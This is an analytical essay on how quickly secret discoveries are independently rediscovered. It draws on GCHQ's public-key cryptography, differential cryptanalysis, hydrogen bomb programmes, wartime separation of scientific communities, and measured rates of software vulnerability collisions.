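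Any constant rediscovery rate λ above zero makes rediscovery certain eventually. If the knowledge stays dangerous indefinitely, withholding it gains 1/λ years on average, and ten times as many searchers reduce that gain to a tenth. But rediscovery is not certain if interest in the problem fades quickly enough. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 a year and falls by about 18 per cent each year as people leave the field. Over all future years, the rate then adds up to only 0.5, which leaves a 61 per cent chance that the discovery is never made again. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that the total has no such limit for important capabilities, because people will eventually return to the problem with better tools as long as development continues.

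## Cryptography: discoveries made in secret and again in public

In two well-documented cases in cryptography, outsiders rediscovered a result that its first discoverer had kept secret. The British intelligence agency GCHQ developed public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics had rediscovered all its main parts by 1977. IBM knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and outsiders published it in 1990.

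### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages needed the same secret key, and somebody had to deliver it safely beforehand. If each pair in a group of 1,000 soldiers needs its own key, the army has to deliver 499,500 keys.

Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with one of his padlocks, so only Bob can open it. The mathematical padlock is a calculation that anyone can do but only someone with an extra piece of information can undo.

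### Ellis, Cocks and Williamson at GCHQ

Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, reports that the British military asked the GCHQ cryptographer James Ellis in early 1969 to look into the problem of distributing keys. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind when he found a 1944 Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper. The recipient, who alone knew the noise, would then subtract it.

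Ellis (1970) showed in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that written messages could work in a similar way. He imagined three enormous tables that everyone, including the enemy, may see. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to look up a coded message in the second table. The recipient then uses the coded message and the random number to find the original message in the third table. An interceptor who lacks the random number has to search the tables, which could take 2^100 trials for a message of about twenty letters. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had proved only that the scheme was logically possible.

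For nearly four years, GCHQ looked for a practical version of Ellis's idea. In September 1973 it hired Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later his mentor described the idea to him, and Cocks told Singh that he solved the problem in half an hour.

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, based an encryption method on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. The recipient announces the product N, and the sender raises the message to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15, and a message of 7 becomes 13. The recipient, who knows the primes, works out that 13 cubed leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and that 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 with both remainders is 7. In practice, the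 primes have to be hundreds of digits long, or an interceptor could find them by factoring N.

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, didn't believe the result and tried to find a flaw in it, but found another method instead. In the version Williamson (1974) described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, the message passes between the two people three times, and each adds and later removes a layer of encryption.

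He then thought of something simpler, a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly chooses 4, calculates 2^4, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. The other secretly chooses 7 and sends the remainder of 2^7, which is 7. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, divides by 11, and gets a remainder of 3, which is the key. With large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees everything they send can't feasibly calculate the key.

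### The academics, 1974 to 1977

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *C.S. 244 Project Proposal* (Merkle, 1974) for a course on computer security. He asked how two sites could communicate securely if they had arranged nothing in advance and an enemy heard every transmission. In one of his methods, both sites guess keywords, scramble them with a one-way function and exchange the results until two match. If there are a million possible keywords and each site tries a thousand, they have about a 63 per cent chance of a match. An eavesdropper would have to try half a million on average to find the matching keyword.

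Merkle's lecturer rejected the proposal. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle describes how he dropped the course, kept working, and submitted a paper to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, in August 1975. The editor, Graham (1975), turned it down that October on the advice of a cryptography expert, who warned that sending key information openly was "extremely dangerous". The journal published the paper in 1978.

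Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 but had no practical way to implement it. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the history centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that Ellis read their paper and wrote in July that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to proceed. A month later they had found the same key exchange as Williamson, which they published in November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then looked for a full encryption method of the kind Diffie and Hellman had proposed. In April 1977 they described the method now called RSA, after their initials, which includes Cocks's method as a special case.

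| Component | At GCHQ | Outside | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 4¾ years to Merkle, 6 years 5 months to Diffie and Hellman |
| Encryption using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | 3 months on paper, perhaps over 2 years |

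The lag for key exchange is uncertain because Williamson wrote the method down long after he thought of it. Singh places the discovery in 1974 and Ellis confirms the delay, but neither gives an exact date.

These are not three separate measurements of how long rediscovery takes, because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman knew what to look for from Diffie and Hellman's published idea. They found a method within ten months of the conference paper, while GCHQ took forty-six months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's note. If Diffie and Hellman had also worked in secret, RSA would probably have taken much longer to appear.

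### Whether the discoveries were independent

GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, and Blaze (1997) told other cryptographers about it on the 16th in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. Because GCHQ was claiming credit for a famous invention twenty years late, its account invited suspicion. Campbell (1999) reports in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called the evidence "thoroughly unsatisfactory". GCHQ had put retyped papers on its website and would not provide copies of the originals, so historians could not check whether anyone had changed the wording or dates.

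Some of these doubts have since weakened. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech by its director. A contributor to the question-and-answer site Cryptography Stack Exchange compared scans of the reports by Ellis and Cocks with the retyped versions and found only trivial differences. The same discussion mentions the security researcher Ross Anderson's theory that officials altered the papers to hide GCHQ's involvement by attributing them to its communications security branch. Even if he was right, the date of the discovery would not change.

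GCHQ could have forged the documents it released as scans, so evidence from elsewhere carries more weight. Bomgardner describes an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth attributed the method to Williamson's secret paper of 1974 and concluded that Diffie and Hellman had made it public. Diffie had also heard a rumour of the British work by September 1982, when he visited Ellis and asked how he had invented it. A story made up in 1997 would not explain either event. According to Campbell, Diffie accepts that the British made the discovery in parallel with him.

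Merkle's proposal is good evidence that the academics learned nothing from GCHQ, since he was an undergraduate and neither his lecturer nor the journal's expert saw the point of it. The order of discovery also differed, with GCHQ finding encryption with primes before key exchange and the academics finding key exchange first. Merkle and Hellman later invented another type of public-key system, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack, which Ellis says nobody at GCHQ had anticipated. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Campbell he had heard many anecdotes of ideas passing between the secret and public worlds, but no specific evidence of a leak has emerged in this case.

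### What the secret finders missed

In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. In his view, an army distributes keys through its chain of command and has no need to talk to strangers. He concludes that the British neither saw their invention as a solution to key management nor thought of digital signatures.

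He is wrong about key management. Ellis's history opens with the "headache" that large quantities of keys caused the armed forces. Ellis wrote it years after the academics had published, so hindsight could have shaped it, but his 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, already describes "remote key setting" as a very profitable use. The scanned original, stamped SECRET, has the same sentence. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) also explains that the number the two people end up with can serve as a key.

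Schneier has a better case on digital signatures. The owner of a private key uses it to transform a message, and anyone with the public key can check that only the owner could have done so. Diffie and Hellman introduced the idea in their November 1976 paper, and nothing GCHQ has released shows that anyone there thought of it first. In a December 1977 GCHQ paper, quoted by the contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis records colleagues' fears that an enemy could impersonate one of the parties.

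GCHQ also made little use of what it had. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He delayed writing up his method partly because he had no proof that it was secure and had come to "doubt the whole theory". Campbell thinks an academic in his position could have asked the best mathematicians in the world for help. They could not have given him a proof, and Diffie and Hellman also relied on the "apparent difficulty" of the same calculation. But publishing a method lets many people attack it, and the method gains credibility as their attacks fail.

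The commercial uses depended on strangers being able to communicate securely, and businesses wanted this far more than armies did. Singh writes that when Diffie asked Ellis about the invention in 1982, Ellis replied, "you people did much more with it than we did".

### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. It encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of a secret 56-bit key into the message and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes.

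Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how differential cryptanalysis works without knowing the key. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference between them. The cipher combines the same key bits with both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. The S-boxes then make some output differences more likely than others. For one input difference, the first S-box has sixteen conceivable output differences, and an even spread over its 32 pairs of inputs would produce each of them twice, but one occurs eight times. By chaining such likely differences through the rounds, the attacker can predict how the two encrypted messages will differ, and a correct prediction reveals something about the key.

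Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, revealed that the IBM team knew the technique by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chose the S-boxes to resist it. No output difference may occur in more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the attacker has at most a one in four chance of a correct prediction at each S-box the difference passes through. The design also forces the difference through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about nineteen over twelve rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the whole prediction is correct less than once in 270 billion attempts.

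The government published the DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had concluded that publishing them would reveal an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and so reduce the United States' lead in cryptography.

Outsiders began to find the technique in 1988. That year Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own investigation. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened, eight-round DES without explaining how it worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, though he may have known from Shamir's demonstration that such a result was possible. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated July 1990, presented an attack that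 broke eight-round DES within minutes on a personal computer. The lag was therefore about fourteen years to the start of outside work and sixteen to publication.

Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full sixteen-round DES was impractical. Coppersmith reports that it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, each encrypted by a machine that held the secret key.

### Why one secret lasted longer

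Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret about three times as long as the general idea of public-key cryptography, if the first period ends when outside researchers began their work and the second ends with Merkle's proposal. The difference may be luck. Even if both discoveries had the same constant chance of rediscovery each year, there would be a 50% chance that one stayed secret at least three times as long as the other.

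The number of outside researchers does not explain the difference. Very few people outside government studied cryptography in 1974, and Merkle could find no earlier work to cite. Ellis wrote in 1987 of considerable academic activity over the previous decade. If only the number of researchers mattered, differential cryptanalysis should have been rediscovered faster than public-key cryptography.

The demand for a solution was clearer for public-key cryptography. Computer networks were growing, anyone connected to one could see that its users needed keys, and Diffie and Hellman presented their idea as a way to provide them. It is harder to set out to find an attack on ciphers, because nobody knows in advance that it exists. Still, Coppersmith writes that many cryptanalysts looked for shortcuts to breaking DES, and suspicions of a deliberate "trap door" gave them another reason to look.

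Outside researchers had a public target in DES, but IBM had strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, the attack they would have needed to discover. Someone who tried an early form of the idea on full DES would have made little progress and might well have given up. A weaker cipher, FEAL, helped outsiders find the method. Biham and Shamir write in the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack. If so, the lag between secret and public discovery depended partly on when somebody published a cipher weak enough to learn on. DES did contain clues. Coppersmith notes that researchers had worked out several of the secret design rules from the published S-boxes, but a rule is hard to interpret without knowing what it guards against.

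### What the secrecy achieved

GCHQ delayed public-key cryptography outside government by a few years and gained little from the delay, because its computers were too slow to use the method widely. It might have hoped the delay would keep strong encryption away from the people whose messages it read. Bomgardner quotes a 1979 article in which the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key methods would lead to better commercial devices and make the agency's work harder. But slow computers would have held back those devices too for much of the period.

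The secrecy also did harm, though Campbell probably overstates it. He suggests that the world was less secure because the designers of nuclear safeguards lacked these methods in the early 1970s. An American who designed systems for verifying arms treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 there were devices using RSA around a Soviet test site. But GCHQ had not invented signatures, so even if it had published Ellis's and Cocks's papers, somebody would still have had to invent them, although that might have happened sooner.

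After 1977 there was almost nothing technical left to protect. Williamson wanted to publish in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers refused. Singh reports that GCHQ considered going public in 1984 but dropped the plan when a retired intelligence officer embarrassed the government with his memoirs, *Spycatcher*. In *UK spooks invent RSA*, Gutmann (1997) quotes GCHQ as saying it finally published because Cocks was about to present other work at a conference and it seemed the right time to set the record straight.

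IBM and the NSA gained more from their silence. They had built the defence into DES before it became a standard, so its users were protected without knowing about the attack. For some sixteen years, the public literature did not explain how to attack other ciphers in this way. That secrecy would have been valuable to an agency that broke foreign codes, though no released document shows how the NSA used it. The delay hurt other designers, who did not know they had to defend against the technique. The silence also damaged trust in DES, because people took the unexplained S-boxes as a sign of a hidden weakness.

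### Secrets missing from the record

We can't infer from either case how often secret discoveries are made again, because agencies are selective about what they release. Ellis wrote that they normally reveal such secrets only when it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". The clearest sign of this is that outsiders have published the same discovery, as they had before both of these disclosures.

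Disclosed cases can make secrecy in cryptography seem to fail more often than it does. Suppose an agency holds a hundred secret results and outsiders rediscover twenty of them. If the agency later admits to ten of those twenty and to none of the other eighty, a historian will know of ten secrets, all of them rediscovered. The historian may then conclude that secrecy always fails, even though outsiders have so far found only twenty of the hundred results.

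The ten rediscoveries that the agency never acknowledges also distort the record, because they look like ordinary discoveries with a single finder. Public-key cryptography looked like that until 1997. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed in the early 1980s that the NSA had discovered it in the early 1970s. Campbell says nobody has substantiated this claim and thinks the NSA had more likely learned of the British work.

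The agencies may not know how many others share their secrets. Kibler wrote in 1979 of ideas that had been known "(as we suppose) only to us". A foreign agency that had made the same discoveries would have had good reason to keep them secret.

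## Weapons, biology and divided research communities

A government can use a secret codebreaking method for years without anyone noticing, but it can't hide a hydrogen bomb test. Historians therefore know fairly precisely when five states first tested a bomb of the modern type. Rival governments learned from the early tests that such a weapon was possible, so the four states that followed the United States were reproducing a known success, not rediscovering it in the strict sense.

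### Five states and one weapon

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light ones. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam conceived the modern, staged hydrogen bomb in the United States early in 1951.

| State | First atomic test | Idea for the staged weapon | First staged test | Lag behind the US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
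| United States | July 1945 | early 1951 | November 1952 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | by January 1954 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | uncertain | November 1957 | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | autumn 1965 | December 1966 | 14 years 2 months |
| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 | 15 years 10 months |

Measured from idea to idea, the lag was about three years for the Soviet Union, nearly fifteen for China and sixteen for France.

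Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a single-stage weapon that used some fusion and was twenty times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes how American experts dismissed it as not a "true" hydrogen bomb, partly because its power had an upper limit. The American weapons designer J. Carson Mark disagreed: "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?" The two types would have had nearly the same effect on people in a target city. Soviet scientists had worked out the main ideas for their weapon by 1949, before Teller and Ulam came up with the staged design, so American secrecy about that design did not delay it.

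The British date is also open to dispute. Britain said the bombs it tested in May and June 1957 were hydrogen bombs, but according to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books, one of them was very probably just a large atomic bomb. The table therefore uses the more successful test of November 1957.

The long Chinese and French lags are weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find. A staged weapon requires an atomic bomb, and China had none until October 1964. It found the staged design about a year later. The Defense Science Board's task force was right that China moved quickly, but only if the time is measured from China's own atomic bomb.

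France had an atomic bomb in 1960 but took another seven years to find the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, blame the Defence Ministry, which refused to pay for the research because it wanted the money for other weapons. Pierre Billaud directed the laboratory responsible from 1962 to 1966 and has his own reputation to defend, but the planning laws of the period support his account because they barely mention the hydrogen bomb. Progress came soon after President de Gaulle demanded a result by 1968.

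### What the Soviet Union learned from spies

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence detailed accounts of American hydrogen bomb research up to 1946. Wellerstein and Geist conclude from declassified Soviet documents that this material was of limited value and did not produce the staged design. Even after Soviet scientists had developed their own version, they were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. The Soviet security services never claimed credit for the design, although they had a motive to do so because it would have embarrassed Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the weapon who became a dissident.

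*Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) offers evidence against this. At a 1996 conference in Russia, De Geer heard the former Soviet intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky say that he had collected documents from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The documents included one of the ideas on which the staged weapon depends, and Barkovsky showed the audience sketches from them.

De Geer also reports that ideas may have passed the other way, from the Soviet programme to the American one. Arnold Kramish, who assessed intelligence on the Soviet programme for the American government, told De Geer that he had passed Ulam a report on Soviet experiments shortly before the breakthrough of 1951. Kramish strongly believed that it had given Ulam his idea. If he was right, even the first discovery was not wholly independent, but De Geer gives no evidence for this beyond Kramish's belief.

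Barkovsky's account is better supported, but having the idea was evidently not enough. Fuchs had helped to develop it at Los Alamos in 1946, and the Americans then took about five years to see how to use it. The first known Soviet memorandum on a staged weapon, which Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich wrote in January 1954, came nearly six years after the London meeting. De Geer himself thinks that both countries had all the main components for some time without realising that they belonged together. Soviet scientists may have got one component through espionage, but they seem to have combined the components themselves.

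Others, including Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, have claimed that a second spy gave away the whole design. Historians called Reed and Stillman's claim sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist found nothing to support it in the Soviet papers released by 2017.

Fallout was another possible source, because the dust from a test contains traces of the weapon. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected some after the American test of 1952, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain by mistake. The Soviet Union had no organised system for collecting fallout until late that year.

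### Britain, China and France

British scientists appear to have worked out the staged design themselves, but they had some American fallout data that may have helped. They had also worked at Los Alamos during the war, although they left before the breakthrough. The British government has released too little to show how much either source helped.

China's programme is better documented. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, describes how it began with a small theory group in December 1960, after the Soviet Union broke a promise to supply a model atomic bomb. Another group later started from the Soviet single-stage design and concluded after about a year that it was a dead end. Nobody knows how China obtained the design, though Soviet advisers had been in the country until shortly before.

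In 1964 and 1965 the Chinese scientists searched foreign publications for clues to how a hydrogen bomb worked. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and reportedly carried them away in jeeps. They found only one sentence, which credited the bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's but gave no hint of what the idea was. The physicist Yu Min found the answer during about a hundred days of work in Shanghai. He explained it to a colleague on 29 October 1965, and the first computer runs supported his idea three days later.

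Zhang's sources are mostly Chinese memoirs and official histories, whose writers had reason to stress self-reliance. But the account includes a borrowed Soviet design and a clerical mistake that happened to give the scientists a useful hint, details no one would invent to flatter the programme. The Soviet design probably slowed China's work, since it led the scientists in the wrong direction.

In France, Michel Carayol proposed the staged design in a short paper in April 1967. His colleagues largely ignored it, and Billaud admits that he reacted badly to it because it looked so unconventional. At a meeting in early September, the laboratory's managers scheduled Carayol's design for testing the following summer, alongside two others that later proved to be mistaken.

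Two weeks later, a French military attaché returned from London with a brief technical hint from Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. Analysts abroad could tell from the fallout of French tests that France was taking the wrong approach. The hint agreed with Carayol's paper, and within two days the laboratory had made his design its priority. Billaud and Journé write that without the paper, the French might not have understood the hint and might have suspected a trick. The French planned a backup device in case the British had misled them.

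Carayol therefore reached the design independently, but his colleagues needed a leak to recognise it. The leak may have saved less time than it seems, because they had already decided to test his design in the summer of 1968. But it removed their doubt about where to put their effort.

All four later states knew that the weapon worked. Billaud and Journé list this among the advantages that French scientists had over the Americans of 1948, along with faster computers and rough information about the size and power of existing weapons. Much of that information was too cryptic for the French to use. The Chinese and the French still spent a long time on approaches that failed, but knowing that success was possible gave them a reason to start again.

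Secrecy did not stop several well-funded states from developing a staged weapon once they knew one could be built. This is much weaker evidence about smaller groups, or about states that never tried. Whether India, Israel or North Korea has a staged weapon is not publicly known. Secrecy is only part of the reason so few states have one, since the materials are also scarce and tightly controlled.

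### The Nth Country Experiment

While the Chinese were searching old newspapers for the secret of the hydrogen bomb, an American weapons laboratory was testing how well secrecy still protected the atomic bomb. In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists to design a working bomb using only unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily another country could join the four that then had atomic bombs.

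The physicists David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and a third, Robert Selden, replaced Pipkorn partway through. All three had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. The laboratory gave them basic computing and technical help but barred them from its classified work. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and laboratory experts calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

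The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory has released only a heavily censored summary, but its experts apparently judged the design credible.

The bomb was never built, so the physicists did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which is the hardest step for most countries, or manufacture any parts. The experts' replies may also have helped them more than real experiments would have, since a new weapons programme has to build its own equipment and can misread its measurements. Only one team took part, so the result is compatible with a success rate as low as one in forty.

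The three physicists had also grown up knowing that atomic bombs work, and they could read nearly twenty years of publications, including many that the American government itself had released. A test of rediscovery should exclude these advantages. Their success shows that by the 1960s the government could no longer rely on keeping the design of an atomic bomb secret, but it does not show how soon someone would have thought of the bomb if nobody had heard of one.

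In the same years, the open literature was apparently enough to design an atomic bomb but gave Chinese scientists almost nothing on the staged weapon. Officials had kept that secret much better, but the Chinese still reached the weapon by working on the physics for several years.

### The withheld botulinum sequence

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin produced by a bacterium found in an infant with botulism. They intended to release the sequence once doctors had a treatment.

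A little over a year later, in late 2014, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration made the sequence public by publishing the genome of the same bacterium. As Lewis and colleagues describe, an existing antitoxin turned out to work, which removed the main reason for secrecy.

Independent rediscovery seems to have played no part in this. The government scientists knew the toxin existed and had the bacterium that made it. Reading a gene from a sample is routine for a modern laboratory, so the sequence could stay secret only while other laboratories lacked the sample. The Californian team could have kept the sequence private for longer by refusing to share the bacterium, but then nobody else could have discovered the team's mistake about the antitoxin.

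An outsider without the sample would have had to find the same bacterium in another patient or in the soil. The length of that search would depend on how rare the bacterium is, and it can't be inferred from the roughly fourteen months that the sequence stayed private.

### Scientists separated by war

War and politics have sometimes cut communities of scientists off from each other. If discoveries are inevitable once the groundwork exists, two communities that start with the same knowledge should keep making much the same discoveries after they lose contact.

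The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied scientific exchange between enemy countries during the First World War. Clancy reports that scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that most conferences between the two sides stopped. The share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent.

Iaria and colleagues translated the titles of papers into English, reduced the words to their roots and used a statistical method to measure how similar the topics were. They compared each paper with the five most similar papers from the author's country, from its allies and from the enemy. From 1914 until the end of the war, papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike. The divergence then stopped, but the papers did not fully converge again, and scientists from the former enemy countries still seldom met.

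Scientists on the two sides of the First World War had read the same journals until 1914, but within four years they were working on noticeably different things. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that existing knowledge determines what people will discover next. Reading a paper seems to have drawn scientists towards some problems and away from others, so a community that missed it worked on different ones.

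But the study measured topics rather than discoveries, and the similarity of two papers' titles doesn't show whether they report the same result. The war also changed what each side needed. A country cut off from imports, for example, has reason to study substitutes for goods that its enemies can buy. Merton thought that practical needs help to direct scientists' attention, so he would have expected some divergence. Four years is also too short to show whether either side would eventually have found what the other had.

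### Mathematics across the Iron Curtain

The Cold War lasted ten times as long. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, also economists, studied how Soviet mathematicians who arrived after the Soviet Union collapsed affected their American colleagues. According to Clancy, they describe whole areas in which Soviet mathematicians were far ahead. Andrei Kolmogorov, who did major work on probability from the 1930s, built a school in Moscow that attracted some of the country's best students for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a problem that the German mathematician David Hilbert had posed in 1900, and later founded a new field of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers.

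In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, even though he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he asked the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers much more often once the two communities were in contact.

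Diaconis's case is strong evidence that rediscovery is not inevitable. He wanted the answer and had the training to look for it, yet a large, well-funded research community did not find it in two decades. This suggests that hiding a whole line of research may work better than hiding only its last step. Americans lacked the earlier Soviet results and the teachers who knew which questions were promising, so they had to rediscover much more than a single theorem.

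People also notice cases like his when two communities meet. A Soviet result that Americans had already found would have surprised nobody, so it would not have made a good newspaper story. Overlapping results can still be important. Cook and Levin's, from Toronto and Moscow, are among the most important in computer science.

The opening of the Soviet Union had less effect on the quality of American mathematics than these stories might suggest. Clancy notes that the total numbers of papers and citations did not change much. He says the most important Soviet ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain during the Cold War, since the separation was never complete, or Americans may have discovered them independently because more people were looking for them.

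Only independent discovery would support the ripeness thesis, and the figures can't separate independent discovery from the other explanation. Both explanations could be true, and most ordinary results may still have had no counterpart on the other side.

Clancy suggests that a better test would be to count how many of the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that did not reach the West had an equivalent there. That count would matter more to someone withholding an important result than the average for all of mathematics would. A researcher would also have to check when each American result appeared, because a match after thirty years would be evidence of eventual rediscovery, but the Soviet holder would still have had the result alone for all that time.

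## Software vulnerabilities: measured rediscovery and the effect of AI

Clancy's proposed count of Soviet mathematics would require experts to decide, paper by paper, whether a Western mathematician had proved the same result. Software security has better records. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's maker did not intend. People who find one often report it to the maker, who logs the date. If one fix resolves two reports, the two people almost certainly found the same flaw. The log also includes flaws that only one person reported, so researchers can use it to calculate a rate of rediscovery.

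When two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability, security researchers often call it a collision. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. Nobody reported it for years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

Governments also need to know how often different people independently find the same software flaw. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret and use it. Keeping the flaw secret is riskier if others are likely to find it and use it against Americans.

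### Two measurements from before AI search

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined vulnerabilities that their finders had kept private. They obtained records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 exploits (programs that make use of a vulnerability). More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public. The data are unusually valuable because they include these still-secret discoveries, which the cryptography record lacks.

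Within a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of vulnerabilities. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted how long a vulnerability would last, so the holder of a stock could not tell which ones would be disclosed first.

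If the chance of rediscovery were constant at 5.7 per cent a year, the average wait for rediscovery would be about seventeen years. The average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of 13 or 14 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that any stock of flaws includes old ones that have lasted because they are hard to find. Another is that an exploit's life can end without independent discovery, for example if a programmer happens to rewrite the faulty code.

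Herr and colleagues instead studied reported vulnerabilities. Of more than 2,600 recorded for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, 12.7 per cent had more than one independent finder. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome between 2009 and 2017, 14 per cent for Firefox, and 21.9 per cent for Android in 2016 and 2017. An earlier study they cite, by Andy Ozment, found that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one party just under 8 per cent of the time.

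Even these records can overcount rediscoveries. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but many of the labels came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. For the revised version, they checked the records by hand and counted a duplicate only if two different parties had reported the flaw, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox were lower. They let Google's testing system count as one of the two parties because Google uses it to find flaws before attackers do.

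The 12.7 per cent figure has no fixed time limit, whereas RAND's 5.7 per cent is a yearly rate. Comparing them over the same period widens the gap. More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so roughly 13 per cent of the Android flaws and 6 per cent of the Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month. The Chrome figure for one month is about as high as RAND's for a year.

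The two studies' results probably differ largely because they examined different kinds of flaw. People who report flaws to Google concentrate on the same few products, often for a reward, and the easiest flaws attract the most reports. RAND's exploits came from specialists. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency has the engineers to combine flaws that are hard to use, while a less capable group may have to wait for one that works on its own, so the agency and the group may look for different flaws.

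Second finders were also easier to see in Google's records. Google's database includes people who reported a flaw the company already knew about, while RAND's data leave out anyone who found one of the same flaws and kept quiet. RAND's figure of 5.7 per cent may therefore understate how often someone else knew about a flaw.

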